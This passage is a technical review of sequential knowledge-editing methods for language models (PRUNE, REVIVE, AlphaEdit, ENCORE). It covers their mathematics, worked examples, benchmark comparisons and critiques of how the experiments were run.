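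PRUNE works better when applied several times during the sequence. On GPT-2 XL with ROME and CounterFact, efficacy after 100 edits was 99% with one application and 100% with several. After 500 edits, it was 56.8% with one and 84.6% with several, while specificity was similar, at 72.3% and 75.1%. These scores use the pairwise rule, under which a collapsed model would have a specificity near 50%. A single late application therefore seems to leave a working model that has lost many of its edits. Restraining the matrix earlier also lets the editor compute later updates from a less distorted model.

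Longer tests of PRUNE have produced conflicting results. Xu and colleagues report an efficacy of 78.9% on LLaMA-3 after 4,000 single CounterFact edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, report an efficacy of 50.3% and a specificity of 49.6% after 3,000 edits, which are typical scores for a collapsed model under the pairwise rule. Xu and colleagues probably used a stricter rule, because they report scores of exactly zero for ROME and MEMIT, which a pairwise rule would be unlikely to produce. A stricter rule would lower PRUNE's score, so it does not explain their higher result. Different values of α, different underlying editors or more frequent applications of PRUNE could explain the gap.

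In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues gave PRUNE the same test as RECT, and it too delayed collapse by at most a few hundred edits. PRUNE was also slower, taking 28 hours to make 10,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-3, compared with 16 for MEMIT or RECT.

### A rival account: damage to W's dominant directions

Zhang and colleagues criticise PRUNE for limiting the size of an update without considering which of W's directions the update disturbs. In their January 2026 study, they argue that general ability depends on the original matrix's dominant singular directions, those with the largest singular values, and that editing gradually corrupts these directions. They tested this on the feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-3 in three steps.

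They first rebuilt the matrices from only their largest components. The components that made up the top 5% of the sum of singular values recovered 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language-understanding tasks. But these tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model would recover part of the score just by guessing in the right format.

Next, they split the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum, and added random noise of equal total size to one group at a time. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom three did little. This suggests that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, which the condition number does not capture. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the top groups contain fewer directions, each with a larger singular value, so the same amount of noise disturbs each direction more.

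Finally, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. They compared the dominant part of the edited matrix with that of the original after every round and tracked how far individual singular vectors had rotated. Editing success and general ability fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. By then, the leading directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

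The timing only partly fits their account. Individual vectors rotated gradually, but the similarity of the dominant part as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The rotation could also occur because the sum of the updates has a singular value far above any of W's. The direction of that sum would then become the leading direction of the edited matrix, even if W's own directions survive. Ma and colleagues' account predicts the same pattern.

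### REVIVE: filtering by direction

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, gives a more direct test. It uses W's singular vectors to write each update as a grid of coefficients uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ. Each coefficient measures how strongly the update connects input direction j to output direction i. REVIVE sets a coefficient to zero if either direction is dominant. By default, the dominant directions are those with the largest singular values that together make up 10% of the sum of all singular values. The researchers recompute the decomposition from the current matrix before each update.

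Suppose W is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, only the first direction is protected, and the update has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4). REVIVE keeps only the 0.4. PRUNE would keep the whole update, because the update's largest singular value is about 0.55, far below W's largest, 4.

The table shows efficacy in percent after 10,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model and dataset | MEMIT | MEMIT + REVIVE | PRUNE | PRUNE + REVIVE |
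|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 62.3 | 95.6 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-3, ZsRE | 0.1 | 83.5 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 54.0 | 97.6 | 52.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 0.1 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 63.1 |

REVIVE rescues both methods, but it works better with plain MEMIT. PRUNE runs on top of another editor, here probably MEMIT. If so, adding PRUNE's restraint to REVIVE lowered efficacy by 11 to 27 percentage points. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that the large singular values hold redundant information. Once REVIVE has filtered the updates, the edits seem to need the components that PRUNE shrinks.

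On LLaMA-3, editors combined with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of the model's original performance on language-understanding tasks after 10,000 edits, whereas MEMIT alone reduced it almost to zero by 3,000. REVIVE also works with MEND. On GPT-J, MEND's efficacy on ZsRE fell to 2.4% after 50 single edits, but with REVIVE it was still 81.2% after 1,000. PRUNE extended MEND's useful range on LLaMA-2 to only about 20 edits.

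Protecting more directions makes edits less effective. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 10% to 30% on LLaMA-3, specificity on CounterFact rose from 62% to 72%, but efficacy fell from 96% to 89% and success on paraphrases from 85% to 68%. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for calling the threshold optimal, and that they studied only feed-forward layers.

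These results suggest that filtering updates by direction is much more effective than PRUNE's limit on size, but they do not prove that corrupted directions cause collapse. REVIVE also greatly reduced the growth of the edited matrix, and that growth could explain the collapse instead. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* derives exponential growth of the matrix's norm under sequential editing. A decisive test would remove an equally large part of each update from W's weaker directions and check whether the model still collapsed.

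## October 2024: AlphaEdit confines updates to a null space

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues posted in October 2024, restricts every update to input directions that the preserved keys do not use, so an update of any size leaves the outputs at those keys unchanged. RECT and PRUNE, by contrast, shrink updates without checking which keys they affect. The AlphaEdit paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*, an article by NUS Computing. Several of the researchers worked at NUS.

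Fang and colleagues object that MEMIT balances errors on the preserved keys against errors on the new facts, and argue that existing editors favour the new facts. MEMIT's settings partly support this. It gives a weight of 15,000 to an average over 100,000 preserved keys, so each one counts 0.15 times as much as a new key, although there are far more preserved keys. AlphaEdit replaces the penalty for errors on the preserved keys with a constraint.

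### Directions that no preserved key uses

The null space of K₀ (called the left null space in textbooks) consists of all directions x perpendicular to every preserved key, meaning xᵀK₀ = 0.

Each row of an update Δ is itself a direction in the space of keys, and its inner product with a key gives the shift in one coordinate of the output. If every row lies in the null space, all these inner products are zero at the preserved keys. An ordinary update does not have this property, but a projector P can give it. Multiplying Δ by P on the right removes from each row every component outside the null space, so ΔPK₀ = 0 and

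(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = V₀.

The sum of a thousand such updates also gives zero at the preserved keys, whereas MEMIT's small errors there can add up.

The protection also covers any weighted sum of the sampled keys. Such a sum can be written as K₀c, where c is a list of weights, and ΔPK₀c is zero because ΔPK₀ is zero. A fact outside the sample is therefore protected if its key is such a sum. However, AlphaEdit cannot write a new fact with such a key, because the constraint fixes the output for that key.

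### Building the projector

K₀ has 100,000 columns, too many to work with directly. Fang and colleagues instead use K₀K₀ᵀ, a square matrix that has the same null space and only as many rows as a key has entries. If xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0, so K₀ᵀx = 0.

They build P for each edited layer as follows:

1. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and its eigendecomposition UΛUᵀ. This gives a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, the eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue.
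2. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a small threshold.
3. Put the remaining eigenvectors into a matrix Û as columns, and set P = ÛÛᵀ.

The eigenvalue of a direction u is ‖K₀ᵀu‖², the sum of the squared components of all preserved keys along u, so it measures how heavily general text uses that direction. P does not depend on the facts to be edited, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

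In theory the threshold should be zero, but in practice eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues give a threshold of 10⁻², whereas Liu and colleagues, in *BetaEdit*, cite 0.02 as AlphaEdit's value. With either value the null space is approximate, so each update slightly changes the outputs at preserved keys.

The strictness of the threshold depends on the scale of the matrix. The formula K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over keys, but Fang and colleagues also call it a covariance matrix, which usually implies an average. With 100,000 keys, a threshold of 0.01 on the average corresponds to 1,000 on the sum, so someone who reimplements the method from the formula alone could get a very different projector.

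### The source in continual learning

The projection comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks without access to the data from earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adam-NSCL, a method for image classifiers. It takes each training step computed by Adam, a standard optimiser, and projects it into the approximate null space of the inputs each layer received during earlier tasks.

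Wang and colleagues faced the same problem that eigenvalues are never quite zero. They set the threshold at a multiple, a, of the smallest eigenvalue instead of at a fixed value. They also checked that the eigenvalues of the directions they treated as empty made up less than 5% of the sum of all eigenvalues.

In their tests on ten tasks made from the image dataset CIFAR-100, loosening the threshold by raising a from 10 to 50 increased the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Average accuracy over all tasks still rose, from 73.8% to 75.0%, because the network had more room to learn. On 25 tasks from another dataset, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks grew from 6.1 to 11.6 points, and average accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.1%.

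Unlike Adam-NSCL, the method it draws on, AlphaEdit computes P only once, from general text, and protects its earlier edits by other means. Adam-NSCL adds the inputs of each finished task to its covariance matrix and recomputes the null space, so newly learned tasks get the same protection as old ones.

### The objective and its solution

Fang and colleagues start from MEMIT's objective and change it in four steps. They write the update as XP, where X can be any matrix, so that it always lies in the null space. They drop the term for the preserved keys, which is now zero. They add a ridge term, a penalty on the size of the update. For sequential editing they also add a penalty on changes at the history keys Kₚ, the keys of facts edited in earlier steps. With a general weight λ on the ridge term, the objective is

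minimise ‖(W + XP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖XPKₚ‖² + λ‖XP‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to X to zero, with R = V₁ − WK₁ and the projector's properties P = Pᵀ and P² = P, gives

(XPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + XPKₚKₚᵀP + λXP = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain XP and solving for the update Δ = XP gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

The factor RK₁ᵀP pairs each residual with the part of its key that lies in the null space. Inside the brackets, K₁K₁ᵀP accounts for overlap among the facts in the current batch, and KₚKₚᵀP limits the update in directions that earlier edits use. The term λI makes the bracketed matrix invertible and keeps the update from becoming very large when little of a key remains after projection.

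The matrix KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI is invertible because the first two terms sum to a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and adding λI makes all the eigenvalues positive. The appendix of the AlphaEdit paper instead bases its proof on the claim that KₚKₚᵀP and K₁K₁ᵀP are positive semidefinite, which is not true in general because these products need not be symmetric.

The update lies in the null space even though P comes before the inverse in the formula, because the same update can be written with the projector at the end, as RK₁ᵀ(PKₚKₚᵀ + PK₁K₁ᵀ + λI)⁻¹P.

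The AlphaEdit paper's formula has λ = 1, but Liu and colleagues use 10 and attribute that value to Fang and colleagues. Whether 10 is a strong penalty depends on the length of the keys.

AlphaEdit therefore differs from the original MEMIT in its projection, history penalty and ridge term. Any of these could improve the results, as could the choice of threshold. *FisherEdit* (2026) tried to separate the effects of the projection, λ and the threshold. Inconsistent naming makes the comparison harder to follow. Fang and colleagues give a sequential version of MEMIT that already includes KₚKₚᵀ, while Liu and colleagues call the method "AlphaEdit" without the history penalty and "AlphaEdit-H" with it.

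### One edit in three dimensions

Suppose keys have three entries, the only preserved key is (1, 0, 0), and a new fact with residual r has the key (0.8, 0.6, 0). Let λ be 0.01.

Without protection for the preserved key, the update is r(0.8, 0.6, 0)/1.01 = r(0.79, 0.59, 0), and its norm is 0.99 times that of the residual. It adds 0.99r at the new key, which is 99% of the edit, but it also adds 0.79r at the preserved key, which is serious damage.

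With projection, P has the entries 0, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and only (0, 0.6, 0) remains of the new key. The update becomes

Δ = r(0, 0.6, 0)/(0.36 + 0.01) = r(0, 1.62, 0).

The shift at the preserved key is now exactly zero. At the new key, the update adds 0.6 × 1.62 = 0.97 times the residual, so it still writes 97% of the edit. But the norm of the update has risen to 1.62 times that of the residual, because the update can act only on the smaller component of the new key.

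The contrast between 0.79 and 0 overstates the projection's advantage, because MEMIT also protects the preserved keys. Replacing the projection with a penalty of weight 1 on the preserved key gives the update r(0.02, 1.59, 0). This update also writes 97% of the edit, and it shifts the preserved key's output by only 2% of the residual. The penalty does nearly as well as the constraint in this example because the new key has a large component in a free direction.

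The projection and the penalty differ more when the new key lies almost entirely in preserved directions. For the key (0.995, 0.1, 0), the projected update writes 50% of the edit, and its norm is five times that of the residual. The penalty would write 66% but shift the output at the preserved key by 33% of the residual. *AlphaEdit+* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relaxes the null-space constraint when new facts conflict with preserved ones.

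*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also warns that projection can weaken an edit whose key overlaps with heavily used directions. However, it describes AlphaEdit as multiplying MEMIT's finished update by P. AlphaEdit instead computes the best update within the null space, which lets the update grow to make up for the part of the key it cannot use. In the example, projecting the unprotected update afterwards would leave r(0, 0.59, 0), which writes only 36% of the edit.

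### A penalty for earlier edits

The constraint protects only preserved knowledge. Earlier edits have only the history penalty, which the solution weighs against the new facts.

Suppose an earlier edit has the key (0, 1, 0). Only the second entry of the update can now help to write the new fact, and any change to that entry also shifts the earlier one. With the history penalty the update is

Δ = r(0, 0.6, 0)/(0.36 + 1 + 0.01) = r(0, 0.44, 0).

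It writes only 26% of the new edit and still shifts the earlier one by 44% of the residual. The table gives the change in output at each key and the norm of the update, both as multiples of the residual.

| Protection | New key (target: 1) | Preserved key | Earlier edit's key | Norm of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Penalty on preserved key | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
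| Projection | 0.97 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Projection and history penalty | 0.26 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Projection alone nearly triples the damage to the earlier edit, from 0.59 to 1.62. It moves the new update out of the preserved directions and into the remaining ones, which also contain AlphaEdit's earlier edits. Sequential editing with a fixed projector therefore needs further protection for the earlier edits.

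This example is an unusually hard case because the new fact has no free direction. If the new key is (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) instead, the update can use the third direction. It then writes 96% of the new edit and shifts the earlier one by only 1.5% of the residual. Real keys have thousands of entries, so more directions are usually free at the start of a sequence of edits.

AlphaEdit has less room for new edits as earlier ones accumulate. If ten earlier edits had the key (0, 1, 0), the update would write only 3% of the original new fact and shift each earlier one by 6%. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the norm of PKₚ, the part of the history keys that lies inside AlphaEdit's null space, and found that it grew with the number of edits. They argue that this growth increasingly forces a choice between fitting new facts and protecting old ones.

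A constraint on the history keys would prevent damage to earlier edits but would not solve the shortage of room for new ones. In the example with the earlier key (0, 1, 0), the constraint would remove every part of the new key that the update could use, so the new edit would fail completely.

Edits to the same subject are a particular problem because they have almost the same key. If an earlier fact had the new fact's key, (0.8, 0.6, 0), the update would write 49% of the new edit. This also happens when someone corrects a fact a second time, even though the old value no longer needs protection. *AlphaEdit+* gives earlier edits different weights to reduce such conflicts.

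These percentages apply to a single layer. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit spreads an edit over several layers, and later layers make up part of the shortfall from earlier ones. If each of the five edited layers in LLaMA-3 wrote 26% of its share, together they would write about 48% of the edit.

The history penalty also preserves errors. Fang and colleagues simplify it by assuming that WKₚ = Vₚ, meaning that the current weights give the correct values for all earlier edits. This is false after an update that writes 26% of an edit. The penalty then discourages any change from the current output, including changes that would bring it closer to its target. Penalizing the actual error, ‖(W + XP)Kₚ − Vₚ‖², would let later updates repair earlier ones, but the editor would have to keep information about the old target values. The simplified penalty needs only a running sum of KₚKₚᵀ.

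### Why the history penalty may help general ability

Liu and colleagues noticed that the history penalty preserved both earlier edits and general ability, although it contains no term for general text. They attribute this to a smaller accumulated change. If two edits have overlapping keys, their updates tend to reinforce each other, and the penalty reduces the overlap. They prove that the sum of all updates has a smaller norm with the penalty than without it, assuming that no two updates point in opposing directions.

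In the example, the penalty also has this effect, reducing the norm of the update from 1.62 to 0.44. But much of that reduction comes from leaving most of the new edit unwritten, so a small total change isn't a benefit in itself.

To address this concern, they applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 with versions of MEMIT and compared the history penalty with two other ways of restraining the updates. One doubled the weight on the preserved keys to 30,000, and the other penalised changes at the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead of those already edited. Both somewhat reduced the accumulated change but made editing notably worse. The benefit therefore seems to depend on penalising changes at the keys of edited subjects rather than on a stronger penalty in general.

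### Assumptions behind the guarantee

AlphaEdit's proof applies to the columns of K₀. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model's answers about preserved knowledge stay the same, but this conclusion requires several further assumptions.

The guarantee holds strictly only if the null space is exact. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that estimating it from a finite sample of keys gives only an approximate projector. Liu and colleagues add that K₀K₀ᵀ normally has no zero eigenvalues, in which case only a zero update satisfies the guarantee strictly.

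K₀ must also represent what editing should preserve. *Moir* (2026) tested this by running AlphaEdit with two different samples of keys, one from Wikipedia text and one from its own method. The choice made little difference for OLMo2 and Llama3. For Qwen3, the harmonic mean of six general-ability scores was about 0.20 with the Wikipedia sample and 0.60 with the other, at every number of edits tested. Qwen3's arithmetic and programming scores fell almost to zero with the Wikipedia sample but stayed close to the unedited model's with the other. Encyclopedia articles contain little arithmetic or code, so the directions that Qwen3 uses for these tasks may have been included in the null space. A badly tuned threshold is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each model.

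Suresh and Hariharan argue that AlphaEdit's guarantee no longer covers the intended knowledge if the editor targets the wrong token or module. This is too strong for a wrong token, because the update would still leave the outputs at K₀ unchanged. However, it would write the new fact at a key that the model does not use to recall it. A wrong module is worse if K₀ comes from a different matrix than the one being edited, because the projection then protects the wrong directions.

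History keys can also go out of date when later edits change the lower layers. The penalty then protects outputs at keys that no longer occur. Preserved keys stay valid as long as the null space is exact, because the lower layers' outputs for preserved text do not change.

Finally, the method relies on the layer having a roughly linear effect on the model's output, unless the shift is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues prove that if the updates leave every layer's output unchanged for some input, the network's output for that input also stays the same, however nonlinear the network is. For a language model, this condition requires every token of the prompt to have a protected key in every edited layer. If the prompt also mentions an edited subject, attention can carry the changed value to other tokens.

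When shifts are small but not zero, their effect on the model's answers depends on the later layers, which are nonlinear. The objective measures a shift by its squared length, so it treats all output directions alike. But the later layers may amplify a small shift in one direction enough to change an answer, while a much larger shift in another direction has no effect. Similarly, writing 97% of the residual for a new fact does not guarantee that the model will give the new answer.

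## The first comparison of the three methods, over 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues were the first to compare RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit in one experiment. They drew 2,000 facts at random from each dataset and wrote them into LLaMA3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of 100, so every edited layer received 20 updates. RECT and PRUNE need an underlying editor, which was probably MEMIT, because ROME cannot edit in batches.

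The table gives efficacy and specificity, in that order, as percentages. A collapsed model scores about 50% on CounterFact and about zero on ZsRE.

| Model and dataset | Unedited | MEMIT | RECT | PRUNE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, CounterFact | 7.85 / 89.48 | 65.65 / 51.56 | 66.05 / 61.41 | 68.25 / 49.82 | 98.90 / 67.88 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 16.22 / 83.11 | 98.55 / 63.64 | 98.80 / 72.22 | 86.15 / 53.87 | 99.75 / 75.48 |
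| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 22.23 / 78.53 | 94.70 / 60.50 | 92.15 / 65.13 | 82.05 / 53.02 | 99.50 / 66.39 |
| LLaMA3, ZsRE | 36.99 / 31.89 | 34.62 / 18.49 | 86.05 / 31.67 | 24.77 / 20.69 | 94.47 / 32.55 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 26.32 / 27.42 | 94.91 / 30.39 | 96.38 / 27.79 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 99.79 / 28.29 |
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 22.19 / 24.15 | 79.17 / 26.42 | 81.02 / 24.85 | 21.62 / 13.19 | 94.81 / 25.88 |

### A large gap on LLaMA3

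AlphaEdit has the highest efficacy in every row, but its lead varies widely. On LLaMA3 with CounterFact, it is about 30 percentage points ahead of the other three methods. On GPT-J with CounterFact, MEMIT and RECT succeed on nearly every edit, and AlphaEdit leads them by only about one point.

Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit improves efficacy by an average of 12.54% over the best baseline. For LLaMA3 they report a gain of 32.85%, which is AlphaEdit's lead over RECT on CounterFact in percentage points. PRUNE and plain fine-tuning both scored higher than RECT there. Fine-tuning reached 83.33%, but it ruined the model's text. AlphaEdit's lead over RECT averages 11.1 points across the six rows, or 6.8 points if LLaMA3 on CounterFact is excluded.

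The paper's best-known figure, an average improvement of 36.7%, is harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues describe it differently in the abstract and the introduction. They first present it as the gain from adding the projection to existing methods, then as AlphaEdit's lead over the best baselines.

RECT did much better than its CounterFact score on LLaMA3 suggests. On ZsRE with the same model, its efficacy was 86.05%, compared with 34.62% for MEMIT, and specificity stayed almost at the unedited level. On GPT-J with CounterFact, RECT's specificity was 8.6 points higher than MEMIT's, but its success on paraphrases was lower, at 86.58% compared with 95.50%.

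PRUNE's efficacy was below plain MEMIT's in five of the six rows. Its strangest result was 0.15% on GPT-J with ZsRE, where MEMIT reached 94.91%. Excessive shrinking alone cannot explain this, because GPT-J would have kept its unedited scores of 26.32% and 27.42% if PRUNE had shrunk the updates to nothing. Something else must have damaged the model, perhaps a fault in the implementation or the way PRUNE interacted with later updates.

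### Neighbouring facts and generated text

AlphaEdit substantially damaged nearby facts despite its guarantee. On LLaMA3, specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.48% to 67.88%, more than halfway to the 50% floor. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's specificity was only 1.3 points higher than RECT's. The damage probably occurs because the keys of nearby facts overlap with the edited keys in directions that the preserved keys do not cover.

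AlphaEdit, RECT and the unedited model have similar specificity scores on ZsRE. The reported scores of 24% to 32% must be the share of correct answers. Fang and colleagues define specificity as the share of unchanged predictions, but by that definition the unedited model would score 100%.

Fang and colleagues also recomputed the projector from smaller samples of preserved keys. With a tenth of the usual sample, efficacy on LLaMA3 with CounterFact fell only to 95.21%, but specificity fell to 56.12%. If the full sample has 100,000 keys, a tenth of it is 10,000, too few to span LLaMA3's 14,336-dimensional key space. At least 4,336 directions then satisfy the null-space condition exactly, but keys outside the sample have components along many of them, so edits in those directions can alter neighbouring facts. The other two models show the same trend, although several of their scores for a fifth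 and a tenth of the sample are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

Apart from efficacy, AlphaEdit's clearest advantage on LLaMA3 is in the generated text. Fluency was 635 before editing and 622 after AlphaEdit, compared with 527 after RECT, 437 after MEMIT and 418 after PRUNE. The fluency score measures only how repetitive the text is, so fluent text can still be false. In one example, an edit changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. After editing with RECT, GPT-2 XL produced little more than a string of "Romania to Romania". After editing with AlphaEdit, it wrote proper sentences but named Bari, an Italian city, as the Romanian capital.

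### Other models and datasets

AlphaEdit's lead was smaller on two further models, Gemma and phi-1.5. Its success on CounterFact paraphrases was 67.83% on Gemma, compared with 60.36% for MEMIT, and 65.12% on phi-1.5, compared with 58.92% for RECT. Even its efficacy on phi-1.5 was only 70.79%, compared with near-perfect scores on the three main models.

Fang and colleagues also tested recent facts from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit wrote 96.10% of them, RECT 82.47% and MEMIT 56.25%. But the researchers had filtered out examples with unusually large hidden states, because making those edits could destabilise the model. A deployed editor would need a similar filter or another way to handle such facts.

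A model may also be unable to reason with a fact that has been written into it. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine an edited fact with others, GPT-J answered 5.03% correctly after AlphaEdit and 3.35% after MEMIT. When it reasoned step by step, the scores rose to 9.14% and 6.13%.

A further comparison included GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook and leaves the original weights unchanged. On LLaMA3 with CounterFact, GRACE had higher specificity than AlphaEdit (72.23% compared with 67.88%), but it succeeded on only 50.14% of paraphrases, while AlphaEdit succeeded on 94.22%. AlphaEdit's projection added almost nothing to the running time. A batch of 100 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3 took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 seconds with MEMIT.

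### General ability up to 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues measured LLaMA3's general ability by its F1 scores on six tasks: sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, two language-inference tasks, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. AlphaEdit kept the model at its original level on all six through 3,000 edits. With the other editors, every score was falling rapidly towards zero after 2,000 edits. Halving the batch size, which doubles the number of updates, gave a similar result.

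The models' F1 scores fell towards zero on all six tasks, including MMLU, which suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers. A zero on a single two-choice task would be weaker evidence, because a model can score zero there by never giving the positive answer.

The test is narrower than the one Gu and colleagues used for RECT. In all six tasks the model chooses from a few fixed answers, and none involves summarisation, dialogue or solving arithmetic problems in free text. AlphaEdit may therefore have damaged abilities that these tasks do not measure. The *Moir* study later found such damage to arithmetic and programming on Qwen3.

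Fang and colleagues take the collapse of the other methods as confirmation that the usual objective, which balances new facts against preserved keys, is inherently flawed. The GPT-J results make that hard to accept, because MEMIT used the same objective there and did not collapse within 2,000 edits. It wrote 98.55% of the CounterFact edits, with a fluency of 546, compared with 622 for the unedited model.

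### Hidden states before and after editing

To look for the cause of the damage, Fang and colleagues collected hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar points close together. AlphaEdit left the distribution of points almost unchanged on all three models, while the other methods shifted it. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to the new facts.

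The plots support the claim that AlphaEdit disturbs the model less, but they measure the disturbance poorly. t-SNE does not preserve large distances or the overall shape of the data, so the size and direction of a shift in the plot mean little. A cloud of points can also keep its shape while the points for individual prompts swap positions within it, which would still change the model's answers.

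Fang and colleagues measured the shifts in four ways, including the overlap between the old and new distributions and the Hausdorff distance, which a single outlier can determine. Adding the projection to the other editors reduced the shift on every measure. Comparing each prompt's full, high-dimensional vector before and after editing would have been a more direct test.

### Adding the projection to RECT and PRUNE

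The defences can be combined. In the same study, Fang and colleagues added the projection to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE and report average gains of 28.24% in editing performance and 42.65% in general ability. They also split CounterFact into categories, such as facts about languages, each with at least 300 examples. With the projection, every method averaged over 90% across efficacy and generalisation, even in the harder categories.

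PRUNE is compatible with null-space projection. It changes the singular values of the summed updates but keeps their input directions, so a sum that lies in the null space stays there.

When the projection is added to RECT, the result depends on whether it comes before or after RECT's deletion step. Suppose the preserved key is (1, 1, 0) and one row of a projected update is (0.3, −0.3, 0.2), which has no effect at that key. If RECT then deletes the second entry, the output at that key shifts by 0.3. Projecting after the deletion instead turns (0.3, 0, 0.2) into (0.15, −0.15, 0.2), which removes the shift but makes the row no longer sparse. Fang and colleagues describe the projection as a single added line of code and do not explain whether it goes before or after the deletion.

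The average gains show how much the projection helps the other methods, not how much RECT or PRUNE would help AlphaEdit. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues later added RECT and PRUNE separately to a version of AlphaEdit without its history penalty, and their results suggest that both contribute little.

### Were the baselines at a disadvantage?

AlphaEdit's developers, Fang and colleagues, ran the comparison themselves, and Suresh and Hariharan published an independent replication only in June 2026. PRUNE's results need the most caution. No public code existed, so Fang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. They report setting its "threshold for retaining eigenvalues" to e, but in PRUNE e is a base for the logarithm, not a threshold. This may be loose wording, or their implementation may have differed from the original.

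The comparison also tested PRUNE under new conditions. Ma and colleagues had edited one fact at a time, mostly for up to 200 edits. PRUNE's formula does not require this, but the number of times it is applied matters, and Fang and colleagues do not report that number.

Part of AlphaEdit's large lead over MEMIT on LLaMA3 may come from poor tuning of MEMIT. Fang and colleagues gave MEMIT's preserved keys a weight of 15,000, the value Meng and colleagues had chosen for GPT-J. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, that the best weight varies between models. In their test of 10,000 single CounterFact edits on LLaMA3, a version of MEMIT with a history penalty failed completely at weights up to 20,000 but worked reasonably well at 50,000.

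A more basic uncertainty is whether the baselines had a history penalty at all. In the main text, Fang and colleagues include the history term KₚKₚᵀ in MEMIT's formula for sequential editing, although the original MEMIT does not have it. In the appendix, they write that they ran the baselines with each paper's original code, apart from PRUNE and a few shared settings. This suggests that MEMIT and RECT ran without the penalty, which contradicts the formula if it was meant to describe the baseline. The instructions for the released code list the MEMIT code as one of its foundations but do not give the baselines' formula. The published descriptions therefore do not establish whether MEMIT, RECT or PRUNE ran with the penalty.

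The scores suggest that MEMIT was run without the penalty in this comparison, where its efficacy on LLaMA3 was 65.65% after 20 batches of edits. In the later geometry-aware study by Liu and colleagues, MEMIT with the penalty reached 99.0% after 2,000 single CounterFact edits. The two experiments must also differ in other ways, because AlphaEdit's efficacy was only 50.1% in the later study.

If the baselines had no history penalty, AlphaEdit's lead in the main table reflects both the projection and the protection of earlier edits, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment that added the projection to existing editors is better evidence for the projection's effect, provided that the runs with and without it treated earlier edits the same way.

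## From February 2025: 10,000 edits and the growth of edited weights

AlphaEdit preserved LLaMA3's general ability through 3,000 edits, but it performed poorly in longer tests. In February 2025, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 sequential CounterFact edits in batches of 100, the batch size from the AlphaEdit paper, and scored all of them at the end. On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 72.67% and its specificity was 52.90%, close to the 50% of a collapsed model. On LLaMA-2, its efficacy was 61.10%.

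Gupta and colleagues blame two processes. Each edit makes the model too confident in the new fact, and the edited matrices keep growing until their output outweighs that of the other layers. Their editor, ENCORE (Early stopping and Norm-Constrained Robust knowledge Editing), tries to counter both.

### Overconfident edits

During the search for a target value, gradient descent keeps raising the probability of the new object even after it has become the model's most probable output. To measure the effect, Gupta and colleagues edited 1,000 facts one at a time and compared the average probability of the new objects with the probability that the unedited model gives to facts it already recalls correctly.

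| Model | Known facts, unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

With AlphaEdit, the gap is extreme on GPT-2 XL and moderate on the two LLaMA models. Yet AlphaEdit deteriorated least on GPT-2 XL, where its efficacy was 88.58% after 10,000 edits, so overconfidence alone does not predict which model deteriorates first.

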